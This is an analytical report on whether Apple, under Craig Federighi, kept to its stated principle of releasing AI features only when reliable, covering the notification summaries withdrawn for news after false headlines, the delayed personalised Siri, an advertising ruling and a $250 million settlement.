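# Craig Federighi's principle of releasing AI features only when they are reliable, and Apple's record

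## What Federighi has said about when AI features are ready

Craig Federighi, Apple's senior vice president of Software Engineering, oversees the operating systems of the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset. He also leads the company's core AI work, which, according to Apple's profile of him, *Craig Federighi*, runs from the underlying models to the voice assistant Siri. The AI role is newer than his others. In June 2024 John Giannandrea still headed machine learning and AI strategy, so Federighi's earliest remarks on the subject concern features for which the two men shared responsibility.

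Since 2024 Federighi has maintained that Apple releases an AI feature only when it works reliably enough, a position this report calls the release principle. Three later events can be checked against it. Apple released AI notification summaries and then suspended them for news apps, announced new Siri features and then held them back, and released a rebuilt Siri in September 2026.

All three belong to Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the generative AI features (those that produce text, images or speech) in its operating systems. Apple announced it in June 2024 at WWDC, its yearly developer conference, and released the first features that October with iOS 18.1, an update to the iPhone's software. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Phased Release of Apple Intelligence Features* (2024) listed the main ones: tools for rewriting and condensing text, a photo tool that removes unwanted objects,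 and notification summaries, which replace several alerts from one app on the lock screen with a short AI-written line. Most of the processing happens on the device, but heavier requests go to Apple's own servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed not to keep the data. The features are built into programs that people already use rather than a separate app, and a user may not notice that AI is at work or that it has made a mistake.

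### Choosing the tasks, June 2024

Federighi gave an early form of the principle on the day of the announcement, at a question session in Apple's Steve Jobs Theater. He explained that Apple had not built a general chatbot and made a comparison that appears in English in the headline of Creative Collaboration's *Apple on why ‘Apple Intelligence’ isn’t a chatbot* (2024): "We're not taking a teenager and telling it to fly a plane." The headline attributes the line to Apple, but the German outlet heise online, which had a journalist in the room, attributes it to Federighi in its report *Apple Intelligence*.

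The joke's point is that reliability depends on what people ask a model to do. A chatbot accepts any request, which exposes every weakness of the underlying model. According to AppleInsider's summary of the argument, Apple had instead picked a limited set of uses that it knew would be reliable. Giannandrea, on stage with Federighi, went further, saying that Apple had tested the models very thoroughly and planned the features so that known weaknesses of AI would not come into play at all, according to heise online.

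Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, was more careful the next day. When The Washington Post asked how confident he was that Apple Intelligence would not hallucinate, or make things up, he said "not 100%", but added that Apple had thought hard about "the readiness of the technology in the areas that we're using it in", Rappler reported. So Apple's top executives had not promised features without errors. Cook also tied readiness to the particular use, so a single standard for every feature seems unlikely.

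### "When it's ready", October 2024

In July 2024, Gurman (2024) reported in *Apple’s new AI features won’t be ready for the initial launch* that Apple Intelligence would miss the first release of that year's iPhone software. In October, Federighi made his best-known statement about when to release features, in an interview with Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal. He told her that a company could put something out and have it be "sort of a mess". He said Apple's aim was to "get each piece right and release it when it's ready" (quoted from Stern's column in Daring Fireball's *On the Cusp of Apple Intelligence’s Launch, Joanna Stern Interviews Craig Federighi*, 2024).

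By "each piece", Federighi was describing a sequence. Elsewhere in the interview, he said the smarter Siri was "coming in waves" and would benefit "in stages over the coming year", according to 9to5Mac's *Why the Apple Intelligence delays?*. He spoke of an arc of many years, even decades, and of doing it "responsibly". That included privacy as well as accuracy, and he spent much of his answer on privacy because a system that understands its owner has to work with the owner's personal information.

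Apple also had a schedule. MacRumors reported that image generation and a link to ChatGPT were due before the end of 2024, and the most significant Siri features around March 2025. A company can forecast release dates and still release features only when they are ready, provided it delays any that are not. But Apple had gone beyond forecasting, since Stern noted in her column that it was already advertising some features that were not in the October release.

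In the same interview, Federighi said of photographs, "It's important to us that we help purvey accurate information, not fantasy," a line often quoted without that context. He argued that people treat a photo as evidence of what happened, so the new tool would remove a stray object or passer-by but would not, for example, swap the background. He was describing how far a feature should go, and it would be a stretch to read the remark as a promise that everything Apple Intelligence writes will be accurate. Even for pictures, the restraint did not last in that form. At WWDC in June 2026, Federighi himself presented models that let users "create realistic images" and "edit photos like never before", according to the keynote transcript, *Apple WWDC 2026 June 8* (2026).

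Text was the more pressing case because notification summaries were about to reach the public. The description of the Journal's interview video, The Wall Street Journal's *Apple's Software Chief Explains AI Delays, Future of Siri and More*, lists "funny notification summaries" among the topics. Federighi's answer is harder to establish because Daring Fireball, MacRumors and 9to5Mac all wrote about the interview without quoting him on the subject. Daring Fireball, after using the feature, found its occasional mistakes could be funny but considered it solid overall. Odd summaries were already familiar enough to come up in the interview before the feature's general release on 28 October, and months before errors in news summaries led Apple to suspend them.

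### "Reliably enough", June 2025

By the next WWDC, Apple had delayed the most ambitious Siri features, and Federighi had to explain why. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains Siri delays, teases more new features are coming* described him as Siri's recently appointed boss. He addressed the delay in one sentence of the keynote, saying the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025).

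The following day, Stern told Federighi that Apple had more engineers and more cash than almost any other company, and asked why it couldn't make the thing work. He replied that early versions had been promising, but once Apple's own staff began "living on it internally" they concluded that "this just doesn't work reliably enough to be an Apple product". He added that there was "no need to rush out with the wrong features" just to be first. Earlier in the same answer, according to the transcript, *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025), he said that Apple had "wanted to be the first" to automate tasks on a device reliably. The two remarks are compatible, since a company can want to be first and still decline to rush, but they suggest that the original plan involved more than patience.

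Federighi told the YouTuber Justine Ezarik, known as iJustine, that either Siri becomes "something you can depend on reliably" or people end up not using it. An assistant has to be reliable to be useful, since a person who must check whether it sent a message has saved no effort by asking it.

In October 2024 Federighi had spoken only about when Apple releases things, but in the 2025 interviews he made one new commitment, about announcements. He said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that Apple would name a date for the delayed features "when we're ready to seed it", meaning when it could give developers test versions. He told Stern that he wanted the work "very much in hand" before talking about dates, "for obvious reasons".

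### The sentence about the error rate

Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, sat beside Federighi in the Stern interview and made a remark that people often credit to Federighi. Joswiak said that Apple never wants to disappoint customers, but that it would have been worse to ship something with "an error rate that we felt was unacceptable", and that he would make the same decision again. The transcript labels the speaker "Joz", Joswiak's nickname, and techyes, in a copy of The Verge's report on the interview, also attributes the remark to him.

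The mix-up changes what Federighi seems to have claimed. An error rate, the share of requests or outputs that a feature gets wrong, can be measured, and calling it unacceptable implies a threshold. Federighi's own phrases ("reliably enough", "quality level", "high-quality bar") imply a judgement but not necessarily a measurement. The two executives were defending the same decision, and there is no sign that they disagreed about it. Still, the marketing chief came closest to stating a quantitative standard in the interview, and he gave no figure.

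Apple seems never to have published a release threshold, which would have to state how often a feature may fail before Apple holds it back. It has published tests of its models, and heise online's *Tim Cook* mentions test runs in a long essay that Apple issued about the models in June 2024. But those tests describe how the models performed, without setting a limit on failures. The closest Federighi has come to describing a procedure is his remark about staff living with the software, and outsiders can't repeat that process.

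A percentage alone would not settle much either. Suppose two features each get one output in a hundred wrong. If one summarises fifty batches of alerts a day, the user sees a mistake every two days on average. If the other carries out two spoken requests a day, the user sees a mistake about once in fifty days, but that mistake may be a message sent to the wrong person. For a published threshold to be useful, Apple would need to state what counts as an error and how much harm each kind does.

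### A change of emphasis in 2026

Federighi used the keynote of 8 June 2026, where Apple introduced the rebuilt Siri, to criticise other companies. He said some "appear to be racing forward", pursuing AI for its own sake without clear regard for the people it should serve. This complaint is about motive, although it sounds like the release principle. He contrasted this approach with AI that draws on personal context, works inside everyday apps and protects privacy. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward' Without Regard* (2026) pointed out the irony of his criticism, given that Apple had spent most of two years struggling to improve Siri. Federighi also said that Apple wanted its products to be "even more reliable", but he was talking about its operating systems in general. Apple (2026) repeated the point in its press release.

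His other appearances that week were similar. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) reports that he talked about integration at a press session. MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026) reports that in an interview with Mostly Human he talked about privacy and about not designing Siri to hook its users. Neither account mentions him saying how reliable the new Siri had to be before Apple would release it. He apparently had less to say about readiness when he was presenting a product than when he was explaining a delay.

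### Three ways to read the principle

What would count as breaking the principle depends on which of three things Federighi meant.

On the strictest reading, Apple sets a fixed level of reliability for a feature in advance and releases nothing below it. Federighi's references to a "bar" and to "Apple standards" suggest this reading. Apple would violate this standard by releasing a feature it knew fell short, or by lowering the level to meet a date. Withdrawing a feature after release is weaker evidence of a violation than it looks, because Apple's testing, though done in good faith, may have missed the failures. That defence is less plausible if people were already joking about the failures before the release.

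Federighi's October 2024 remarks better fit a looser reading, in which Apple releases features in stages, each when it is ready. Missing a date is consistent with this principle. Apple would violate it by releasing an unready feature to meet a date, or by holding back a finished one to fill out a launch. But this reading doesn't define "ready", so a company could describe almost any weak release as an early stage. It treats a beta, a released feature labeled as unfinished, as an ordinary step. Someone who holds Apple to a fixed standard would have to ask whether the beta already meets it, or whether Apple is using the label to excuse a lower one.

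The most modest reading of the principle is that a late feature is better than a failing one. Federighi's "no need to rush" supports this reading, and Joswiak's sentence nearly states it. Apple would violate the principle only by knowingly shipping a failing feature to avoid the embarrassment of a delay. Releasing a mediocre feature would be consistent with it, and every delay would count in Apple's favour, even one Apple caused by announcing the feature too early.

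The fixed standard is the closest match to "reliably enough", and it is the reading on which the record could most easily prove Federighi wrong. But there is some reason to be cautious about attributing it to him. He made the staged statement before the public had used any Apple Intelligence feature outside a test version, so it was in effect a forecast of how Apple would behave. The stricter language came in June 2025, after Apple had decided to hold back the Siri features, and an explanation given after a decision is poor evidence that a rule produced it.

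None of these readings limits what Apple may announce or advertise. Stern noticed this gap in 2025, when she told the two executives that they had marketed the missing Siri features. Joswiak replied that Apple had expected to deliver them by the end of 2024.

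## Notification summaries: released, then withdrawn for news

Notification summaries were the first of the features Apple released in October 2024 to cause the company serious trouble. They displayed false headlines under the names of the BBC and other publishers, and Apple switched them off for news apps about three months after the release.

### How the phone writes a summary

When turned on, notification summaries use a language model, a program that writes by predicting likely next words, to condense alerts. If a news app has sent three alerts since the owner last looked at the phone, the model combines them into one short text, which the phone shows on top of the app's stack of alerts, as iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac* explains. The summary separates unrelated stories with semicolons. The feature can also shorten a single long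 alert.

The model runs on the phone. It has about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Apple compressed it heavily to fit the phone's memory. In a July 2024 technical paper, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple reported that the model summarised well in general but did not follow the company's specification for summaries. Engineers therefore trained an adapter, a small add-on that specialises the model for one task. They had Apple's larger server model write example summaries of emails, messages and notifications, filtered out the bad ones, and trained the adapter on the rest. They also had to correct the small model's tendency to answer questions in an alert instead of summarising them.

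News alerts are hard to summarize with this method. Editors have already cut headlines to a few words, so little more can be removed without changing the facts. Shortening "arrest warrant" to "arrest", for example, reports an arrest that may not have happened. The paper describes filters that check for harmful content, but a false headline in ordinary language would probably pass them.

The display makes any mistake worse because the summary appears next to the publisher's logo, where the publisher's own words would normally be, and at first only a small icon marked it as AI-written. The phone writes the summary after the alerts arrive, so the publisher can't correct it. Apple presumably doesn't see it unless a user reports it.

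### What Apple's own tests found

Apple had measured the quality of its summaries months before the release. Apple (2024) explained in its June essay on the models that it used 750 responses for each type of summary, covering single items and stacks of varying length. The raters, according to the July paper, were full-time Apple employees with degrees in writing-related subjects. They saw the specification, the original text and the summary, and marked the summary "good", "neutral" or "poor" on five points:

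- whether it read well and was brief
- whether it captured the essential points
- whether it stayed true to the original, which the paper calls groundedness
- whether it followed the required style and format
- whether it contained anything harmful

A summary counted as good overall only if it was good on all five points, and as poor if it was poor on any one. The raters judged 74.9% of notification summaries good and 10.0% poor, and the other 15% or so fell in between.

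The 10% counts summaries rated poor, which could mean anything from a clumsy sentence to an invented death. The paper doesn't separate false summaries from clumsy ones, or news alerts from other notifications such as delivery notices. The share of news summaries that were false could have been much lower than 10%, or higher if headlines are as hard to summarize as they look. Apple may also have improved the model between July and October.

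Still, Apple knew that about one notification summary in ten failed to meet its own specification in some way. It also wrote in the June essay that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance", which is hard to reconcile with Giannandrea's assurance that same month that known weaknesses of AI would not come into play. In both documents, Apple answered that its summaries were better overall than those of other small models. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they were good enough to appear under a newspaper's name.

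### The BBC alert and the others

Apple Intelligence reached British users on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. The BBC complained to Apple that week. A summary of three BBC alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", as a screenshot in BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* shows. Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, in New York, but he had not shot himself.

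The other two items in the summary were correct. One concerned a Syrian mother's hopes that Bashar al-Assad, the deposed president, would be held to account for what he had done, and the other a police raid on the office of South Korea's president. A reader who recognised those two stories had good reason to believe the third. The summary named the right man and correctly referred to a shooting, but it said he had shot himself, when he was accused of shooting someone else. The BBC did not print its original alert beside the summary, so it is unclear which words led to the error.

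An earlier case had circulated in the United States. On 21 November, a summary of New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. A journalist at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, posted a screenshot, which the BBC could not independently verify.

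More errors followed in January. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes a summary saying that Littler had won the world championship when he had only won his semi-final. Within hours, some users of the BBC Sport app received another summary, which said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. It also described Nadal as Brazilian, though he is Spanish. Silicon UK's *Apple’s AI Produces False Headline About Darts Championship* traced the summary to a story about a gay Brazilian player. Journalists and social media users also reported errors in summaries of Sky News and The Washington Post.

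In the Netanyahu and Littler cases, the false summary describes something that could follow the real event, since an arrest often follows a warrant and a title may follow a semi-final win. A model that predicts likely words might well make this kind of mistake, although the screenshots alone can't prove this was the cause. Such errors are harder to catch than nonsense because they are plausible.

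### Why a low error rate is not enough

Nobody outside Apple knows how often news summaries were false. Screenshots show only the mistakes that someone noticed and posted, and Apple did not disclose how many reports it received from users. Even a very low error rate can produce a lot of false headlines when there are many summaries.

As a hypothetical example, if 20 million phones each showed four news summaries a day, and one summary in 10,000 contained a false statement, 8,000 of the 80 million daily summaries would be false. The owner of any one phone would see a false summary about once in nearly seven years. The feature would seem almost perfect to that person, but publishers would face thousands of false headlines under their names every day.

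On the same figures, ordinary testing might reveal little. A sample of 750 summaries would most likely contain no false statements. A thousand employees using the feature for a month would see 120,000 summaries, about a dozen of them false, and would have to compare each summary with the original alerts to notice the errors. The kind of staff trial that Federighi later described for Siri works for a feature that fails often and obviously, but is much less likely to expose rare errors in convincing prose.

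The actual error rate was probably not that low, given Apple's ratings and how quickly examples appeared. In that case the problem should have been visible inside the company too.

### From complaint to suspension

Apple declined to comment when the BBC first reported the Mangione alert. Its first substantive reply came on 6 January 2025, more than three weeks later. Apple said that its AI features were in beta and that an update "in the coming weeks" would make it clearer when text was a summary, according to the statement in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). It also asked users to report unexpected summaries. Apple's first remedy, a clearer label, would have left the false headlines in place. BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reported fresh calls for Apple to withdraw the feature.

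Ten days later, on 16 January, Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3 that turned news summaries off, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported. Apple released the public version on 27 January, according to its *About the security content of iOS 18.3 and iPadOS 18.3* (2025). People who did not run test software could therefore keep receiving AI-written news summaries for another eleven days, unless they turned them off.

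The update made these changes:

- Apple turned off summaries for all news and entertainment apps, which the settings menu now listed as "Temporarily Unavailable".
- Summaries from other apps appeared in italics, in addition to the existing icon.
- The setup screens carried a prominent beta label and warned that the feature made mistakes.
- Users could turn summaries off for one app by swiping on its notification, without going into the settings menu.

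Apple left all other summaries on, including those of emails and private messages, though there is no sign that the model was more accurate with them. The BBC had noted reports of inaccurate email and text summaries, and the July paper covers all three kinds with the same on-device model. Mistakes in news summaries harm different people. Someone who sees a garbled summary of their sister's message can open the message itself, whereas a garbled BBC alert misinforms strangers and damages an organisation that can complain in public. Apple seems to have withdrawn news summaries because of that harm rather than because they fell below any measured level of reliability.

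Federighi does not appear to have commented publicly on the suspension. Apple's statements in January came from unnamed spokespeople. The list of topics for his June 2025 interview with Stern, *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More*, includes the Siri delay, tablets and tariffs, but not notification summaries. He may have discussed them elsewhere, but his best-known explanation of Apple's standard concerns a feature that the company held back, not one it withdrew after release.

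### Was the release a mistake?

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders argued that Apple should never have released the feature for news. It called generative AI "too immature" to produce reliable information for the public, according to Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* (2024). After the suspension, the group's Vincent Berthier said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. No summariser could meet that standard, nor do human editors. The demand therefore amounts to a permanent ban, which is defensible but different from asking Apple to wait until the feature is ready.

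The programmer Simon Willison (2024) argued more narrowly that it was not responsible to have a language model summarize headlines without human review. Human editors make mistakes too, but a newspaper can check a headline before sending it and correct it afterwards. Apple's design allows neither, and Apple could not easily add a human reviewer because the phone generates each summary privately and immediately.

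Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy at City University in London, told the BBC he could see the pressure to reach the market first, but was surprised that Apple had put its name on such a "demonstrably half-baked product". He had no inside knowledge of the decision, but the timing does count against Apple. People were already joking about odd summaries in October, and the Netanyahu screenshot appeared almost three weeks before Apple extended the feature to Britain.

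Apple has a reasonable defence. The summaries were optional and worked only on recent iPhones and some iPads and Macs. Apple described the features as a beta, marked each summary with an icon, and gave users a way to report errors. Once the harm was clear, it withdrew summaries for news, which Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* called a "rare rollback". A company that releases software in stages will sometimes release something too early, and it is fair to judge it by how it responds.

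Some of this defence is weaker than it sounds. Phone owners chose whether to use the feature, but the BBC also bore the risk and had no say. Apple added the prominent beta label and the warnings about errors only in iOS 18.3, after the damage was done. According to AppleVis' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 and iPadOS 18.3* (2025), the same update switched Apple Intelligence on automatically on supported devices, which made the features as a whole less clearly optional, even though users could still turn them off. Apple also took more than two months after the Netanyahu screenshot to remove news summaries from the public version of its software.

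Apple deserves some credit for withdrawing the news summaries, since it could have stopped at the clearer label it promised on 6 January. But the withdrawal was a response to public failure, and it doesn't show that Apple had applied a standard of reliability before the release.

### The return in iOS 26

Apple brought news summaries back on 22 July 2025, in the fourth test version of iOS 26, the successor to iOS 18. Apple said it had improved them to address the confusion over headlines, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). The setup screen asked users to choose among three groups: news and entertainment, communication and social, and all other apps. Only the first came with a warning, in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information," AppleInsider reported. The summaries appeared in italics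 and were labelled as written by Apple Intelligence.

These safeguards make it harder to mistake Apple's words for a publisher's, but they don't make the summaries more accurate, and Apple acknowledges in the red warning that errors remain. Readers have to verify a summary themselves by opening the alerts underneath, which takes the effort the summary was meant to save.

It is uncertain how much the accuracy improved. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported more strange news summaries from the test version. Apple released iOS 26 to the public in mid-September 2025 with news summaries included. About a month later, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* said its writer had seen no reports of a new controversy. That is mildly encouraging, but the lack of reports could be due either to better summaries or to a red warning that put people off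 turning the feature on.

The feature remains in iOS 27, the current version. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to choose which notifications to summarise. It lists no exclusion for news apps and doesn't mention the red warning, so it is unclear whether the warning remains. Apple has also replaced the models. It reported in 2026 that, in tests of general text tasks, raters preferred the new version of its three-billion-parameter model on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3%. The same report gives separate results for spoken voices and dictation but none for notification summaries, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 10% of summaries that Apple's raters judged poor in 2024.

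## The Siri features announced in 2024 and held back in 2025

Apple announced the personalised Siri features in June 2024, advertised them that autumn, and held them back in March 2025 because they failed too often. Unlike notification summaries, they never reached the public in their original form.

### What Apple promised

At WWDC on 10 June 2024, Apple described an assistant that would know what was in its owner's messages, emails and files. In that day's press release, Apple (2024) gave examples of three new abilities:

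- **Personal context.** Asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", Siri would find the flight details on the phone and check them against live flight tracking.
- **Awareness of the screen.** If a friend texted a new address, the owner could say "Add this address to his contact card."
- **Actions inside apps.** Siri would carry out requests such as "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia", using hundreds of new actions in Apple's apps and other companies' apps.

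These abilities depended on two pieces of software, which John Gruber describes in Daring Fireball's *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (2025). A "semantic index" catalogues the owner's emails, messages, files and contacts so that Siri can search them by meaning. Developers use the App Intents framework to let Siri operate their apps.

Apple said some features would arrive "over the course of the next year", without specifying which. The press release mostly used the future tense for the new abilities, but one photo caption read "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps".

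Apple promoted the features again in September, when it introduced the iPhone 16, and then made a television advert about them. In the advert, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier. Siri finds it by searching Ramsey's Mail, Calendar and Messages apps, so Ramsey can greet him as Zac, according to PhoneArena's *Certain iPhone owners are one step closer to receiving their share*. Joswiak later described the advert as "one round" in October. In a comment collected by Tsai (2025), Gruber remembered seeing it a lot during the baseball playoffs and the American football season. The other Apple Intelligence adverts that autumn showed features that were close to release.

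### The delay and Walker's figures

On Friday 7 March 2025, Apple said that the features were taking "longer than we thought" and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". It removed the Ramsey advert from YouTube the following week. The delay hurt Apple because, as Axios argued in *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence*, the missing features set its plan apart from its rivals', while custom emoji and writing help were merely nice to have.

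A week after the announcement, Bloomberg reported on a private meeting of the Siri division. The technology writer Siegler quotes much of the report in *Siri's Quixotic Swim to Hawaii*. Robby Walker, the senior director who ran Siri, told staff that the delay was especially "ugly" because Apple had already shown the features to the public. He said Apple had found that the technology worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time".

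Personalised Siri got between one in five and one in three requests wrong, according to unnamed people who described the meeting to Bloomberg. These figures are the closest thing to a public error rate for personalised Siri, but they come without details of which requests Apple tested or what it counted as working.

Those numbers understate the effect on a user, because people use an assistant repeatedly. If each request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* requests in a row all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

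| Success rate per request | Five in a row succeed | Ten in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 13% | 2% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Even at the top of Walker's range, someone who made five requests a day would see all five succeed on only about one day in three. For a 90% chance of five successes, Siri would have to get about 98% of requests right.

Failures probably weren't independent, though. Some kinds of request may have worked nearly every time and others hardly ever, so some users would have had long runs of success and others repeated failures, depending on what they asked for.

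A system with fairly good parts could also end up in Walker's range. To answer the question about the flight, Siri has to work out who Mom is, find the right message, extract the flight number and look up the arrival time. If each step worked 90% of the time, the whole request would succeed about 66% of the time, or about 81% if each step worked 95% of the time. These step rates are hypothetical, but they show why a chain of actions needs more reliable parts than a single action does.

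In *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, Willison (2025) called features that fail this often unacceptable in a consumer product. Walker agreed that they weren't ready, "even though our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse". He suggested that some of his staff might feel relieved, since anyone using the features in test software had probably wondered whether Apple should release them.

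Bloomberg also reported that, in the weeks before the delay, Federighi told other senior executives that the features weren't working as advertised, and that his concerns led to the delay. If so, he was applying something like the release principle before he had a delay to explain in public, which is better evidence that he holds it than the interviews he gave three months later.

### V1 and V2

In those interviews, Federighi gave his account of what had gone wrong. Apple had planned two versions of Siri's architecture, which he called V1 and V2. V1 was working as WWDC 2024 approached, and Apple used it for what it showed there. He told Tom's Guide that Apple had "high confidence" at the time that it could deliver V1 by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers then spent months extending V1 to more app actions and improving its search, but it did not reach the quality they wanted.

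He told Stern that V1 had worked but failed "off the beaten path", according to the transcript, *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More*. He said this was because people can ask Siri almost anything, and the personal data it has to search differs from phone to phone. One mother's flight number might be in an airline's email, another's might be in a photo of a boarding pass, and a third mother might have texted only "landing around six". Testers can't check every combination of request and data. Federighi's explanation fits Walker's figures well, because such a system can handle a rehearsed request smoothly and still fail a large share of ordinary ones.

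In the spring of 2025, Apple gave up on releasing V1 and moved to V2. Federighi said V2 built on V1, which was "sort of half of the V2 architecture" and which Apple was now extending into "a pure end-to-end architecture" (Levytam, 2025, *WWDC 2025 Interview*). "Half" is probably a loose description, but his account does mean that Apple had announced the features based on a design that turned out to be incomplete.

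By June 2025, Federighi would not name a release date until the features were ready. The executives confirmed only that "in the coming year" meant 2026. When Stern asked whether the new version would do more than Apple had promised, Federighi declined to discuss it because he did not want to "misset expectations". Siri came up by name only twice in that year's keynote, according to iDrop News' *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Explains Why Personalized Siri Still Hasn’t Launched* (2025).

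### Was the demonstration real?

In his March 2025 essay, Gruber accused Apple of presenting "a concept video", an illustration of what a product might one day do, as if it were a working feature. This was a more serious charge than lateness.

Gruber's argument rested on what Apple had been willing to show in person. After the 2024 keynote, Apple staff demonstrated Writing Tools, the photo clean-up tool and other features to small groups of journalists. When Gruber asked whether Writing Tools gave the same result every time, the presenter said no and ran it again. The wording changed slightly, which convinced Gruber that the demonstration was live. Every Apple Intelligence feature released by March 2025 had worked well enough to demonstrate this way. Apple did not show journalists personalised Siri in June or September 2024, or when it announced the delay.

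In June 2025, Stern raised the word "vaporware", which means software that a company promises but doesn't deliver. Federighi rejected the charge, replying that "we were filming real working software with a real large language model".

In Daring Fireball's *Apple’s Spin on the Personalized Siri Apple Intelligence Reset* (2025), Gruber granted for the sake of argument that working code had existed. But he pointed out that the keynote video cut away from the phone at every step and never showed a spoken request and its result in the same shot. He wrote that Apple's own rules require that a feature shown in a keynote could be filmed in a single take, and he thought the software had been too slow for that. His sources in Apple's software group had never seen a version of iOS with the feature before the keynote, which they found very unusual. Bloomberg had also reported that Apple had only a "barely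 working prototype" at the time.

Both accounts can be true. Real software could have produced every shot in the video and still have been too slow or erratic to film in one go. A recording also doesn't show how often the feature failed. If a request worked two-thirds of the time, a crew that filmed it three times would have a 96% chance of getting at least one good take. So even if Federighi is right, the video showed only that the feature could work, not that it worked often enough to meet his standard for release.

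He also argued that critics had exaggerated the importance of the missing features. By his count, Apple spent about 40 minutes of a 100-minute event on Apple Intelligence, including eight on Siri, and it delivered the features shown in four of those eight. The undelivered features therefore took up four minutes, which was 4% of the event, a tenth of the time spent on Apple Intelligence and half of the time spent on Siri. But minutes are a poor measure of importance, and Apple had made an advert about the undelivered features.

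### Releasing and promising

Judged only by what it released, Apple followed Federighi's principle in March 2025. It accepted an embarrassing delay even though it had publicised the features heavily, was under pressure to catch up in AI, and could have released V1 with a beta label, as it had done with notification summaries.

Apple did much worse if the principle also covers promises. Federighi told Tom's Guide that Apple had announced the features in 2024 because "the world wanted a really complete picture" of its thinking about AI. That is a reason to publish a plan, but it has nothing to do with whether the features were reliable. Walker made the same criticism to his staff, telling them that Apple normally shows people its plan after the work is done, but that this time "We showed people before."

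The June announcement is easier to defend than the October advert. Apple usually announces software in the summer and releases it in the autumn, and developers need time to prepare their apps. Even Gruber was "quite certain" that Apple's executives had believed they could deliver the features within the year, so the announcement may have been an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong. But by October Apple was using that forecast to sell phones to people who could not try a test version or judge how likely the features were to arrive.

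Federighi told Stern that he was "not the expert" on marketing, which is fair, and Giannandrea was still in charge of AI at the time. But the marketers presumably relied on engineers to tell them when the features would be ready, so the advert can't be blamed on marketing alone.

### The advertising ruling

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, examined Apple's claims on its own initiative and closed the case on 10 April 2025. Apple's website had listed the new Siri abilities under the heading "Available Now", with footnotes in small print at the bottom of the page. The division found that customers could reasonably conclude from this that the new Siri came with the iPhone 16, which it did not.

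During the inquiry, Apple added a line in bold under each Siri claim: "This feature is in development and will be available with a future software update." The division accepted the corrected version. It did not rule on the Ramsey advert, because Apple had promised to withdraw it permanently. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) quotes Apple as saying that it disagreed with the findings about features that had since become available but would follow the recommendations.

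### The lawsuits and the settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in federal court in California on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the company announced the delay. Other customers brought similar suits, and their lawyers combined the cases into one complaint with 69 named plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had advertised features that did not yet exist and that buyers had overpaid for their phones as a result. Apple replied that it had delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the outset that they would arrive over time. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Clarkson, King, Cotchett and colleagues, 2026), a court filing by the customers' lawyers, gives the history of the case.

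The two sides reached an agreement in principle in December 2025 and signed it the following May. Its main terms are:

- Apple pays $250 million and gets none of it back, however few people claim.
- The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model there between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale.
- Claimants must state that they expected a Siri feature from Apple Intelligence and did not receive it.
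- The standard payment is $25 per phone, which can rise to $95 or fall below $25 depending on the number of claims.

About 37 million phones qualify. The lawyers planned to seek up to $70 million in fees. After those fees and the other expected costs, about $174 million would remain, enough to pay $25 each for roughly seven million phones. If the owners of all 37 million claimed, they would get less than $5 a phone.

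The customers' experts estimated that buyers had overpaid by $61.06 per phone, and in November 2026 the lawyers expected claimants to receive at least that much, according to Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*. Claimants would receive that amount only if claims covered fewer than 8% of the phones. Across all 37 million phones, the estimated overpayment comes to almost $2.3 billion, and Apple is paying about a ninth of that.

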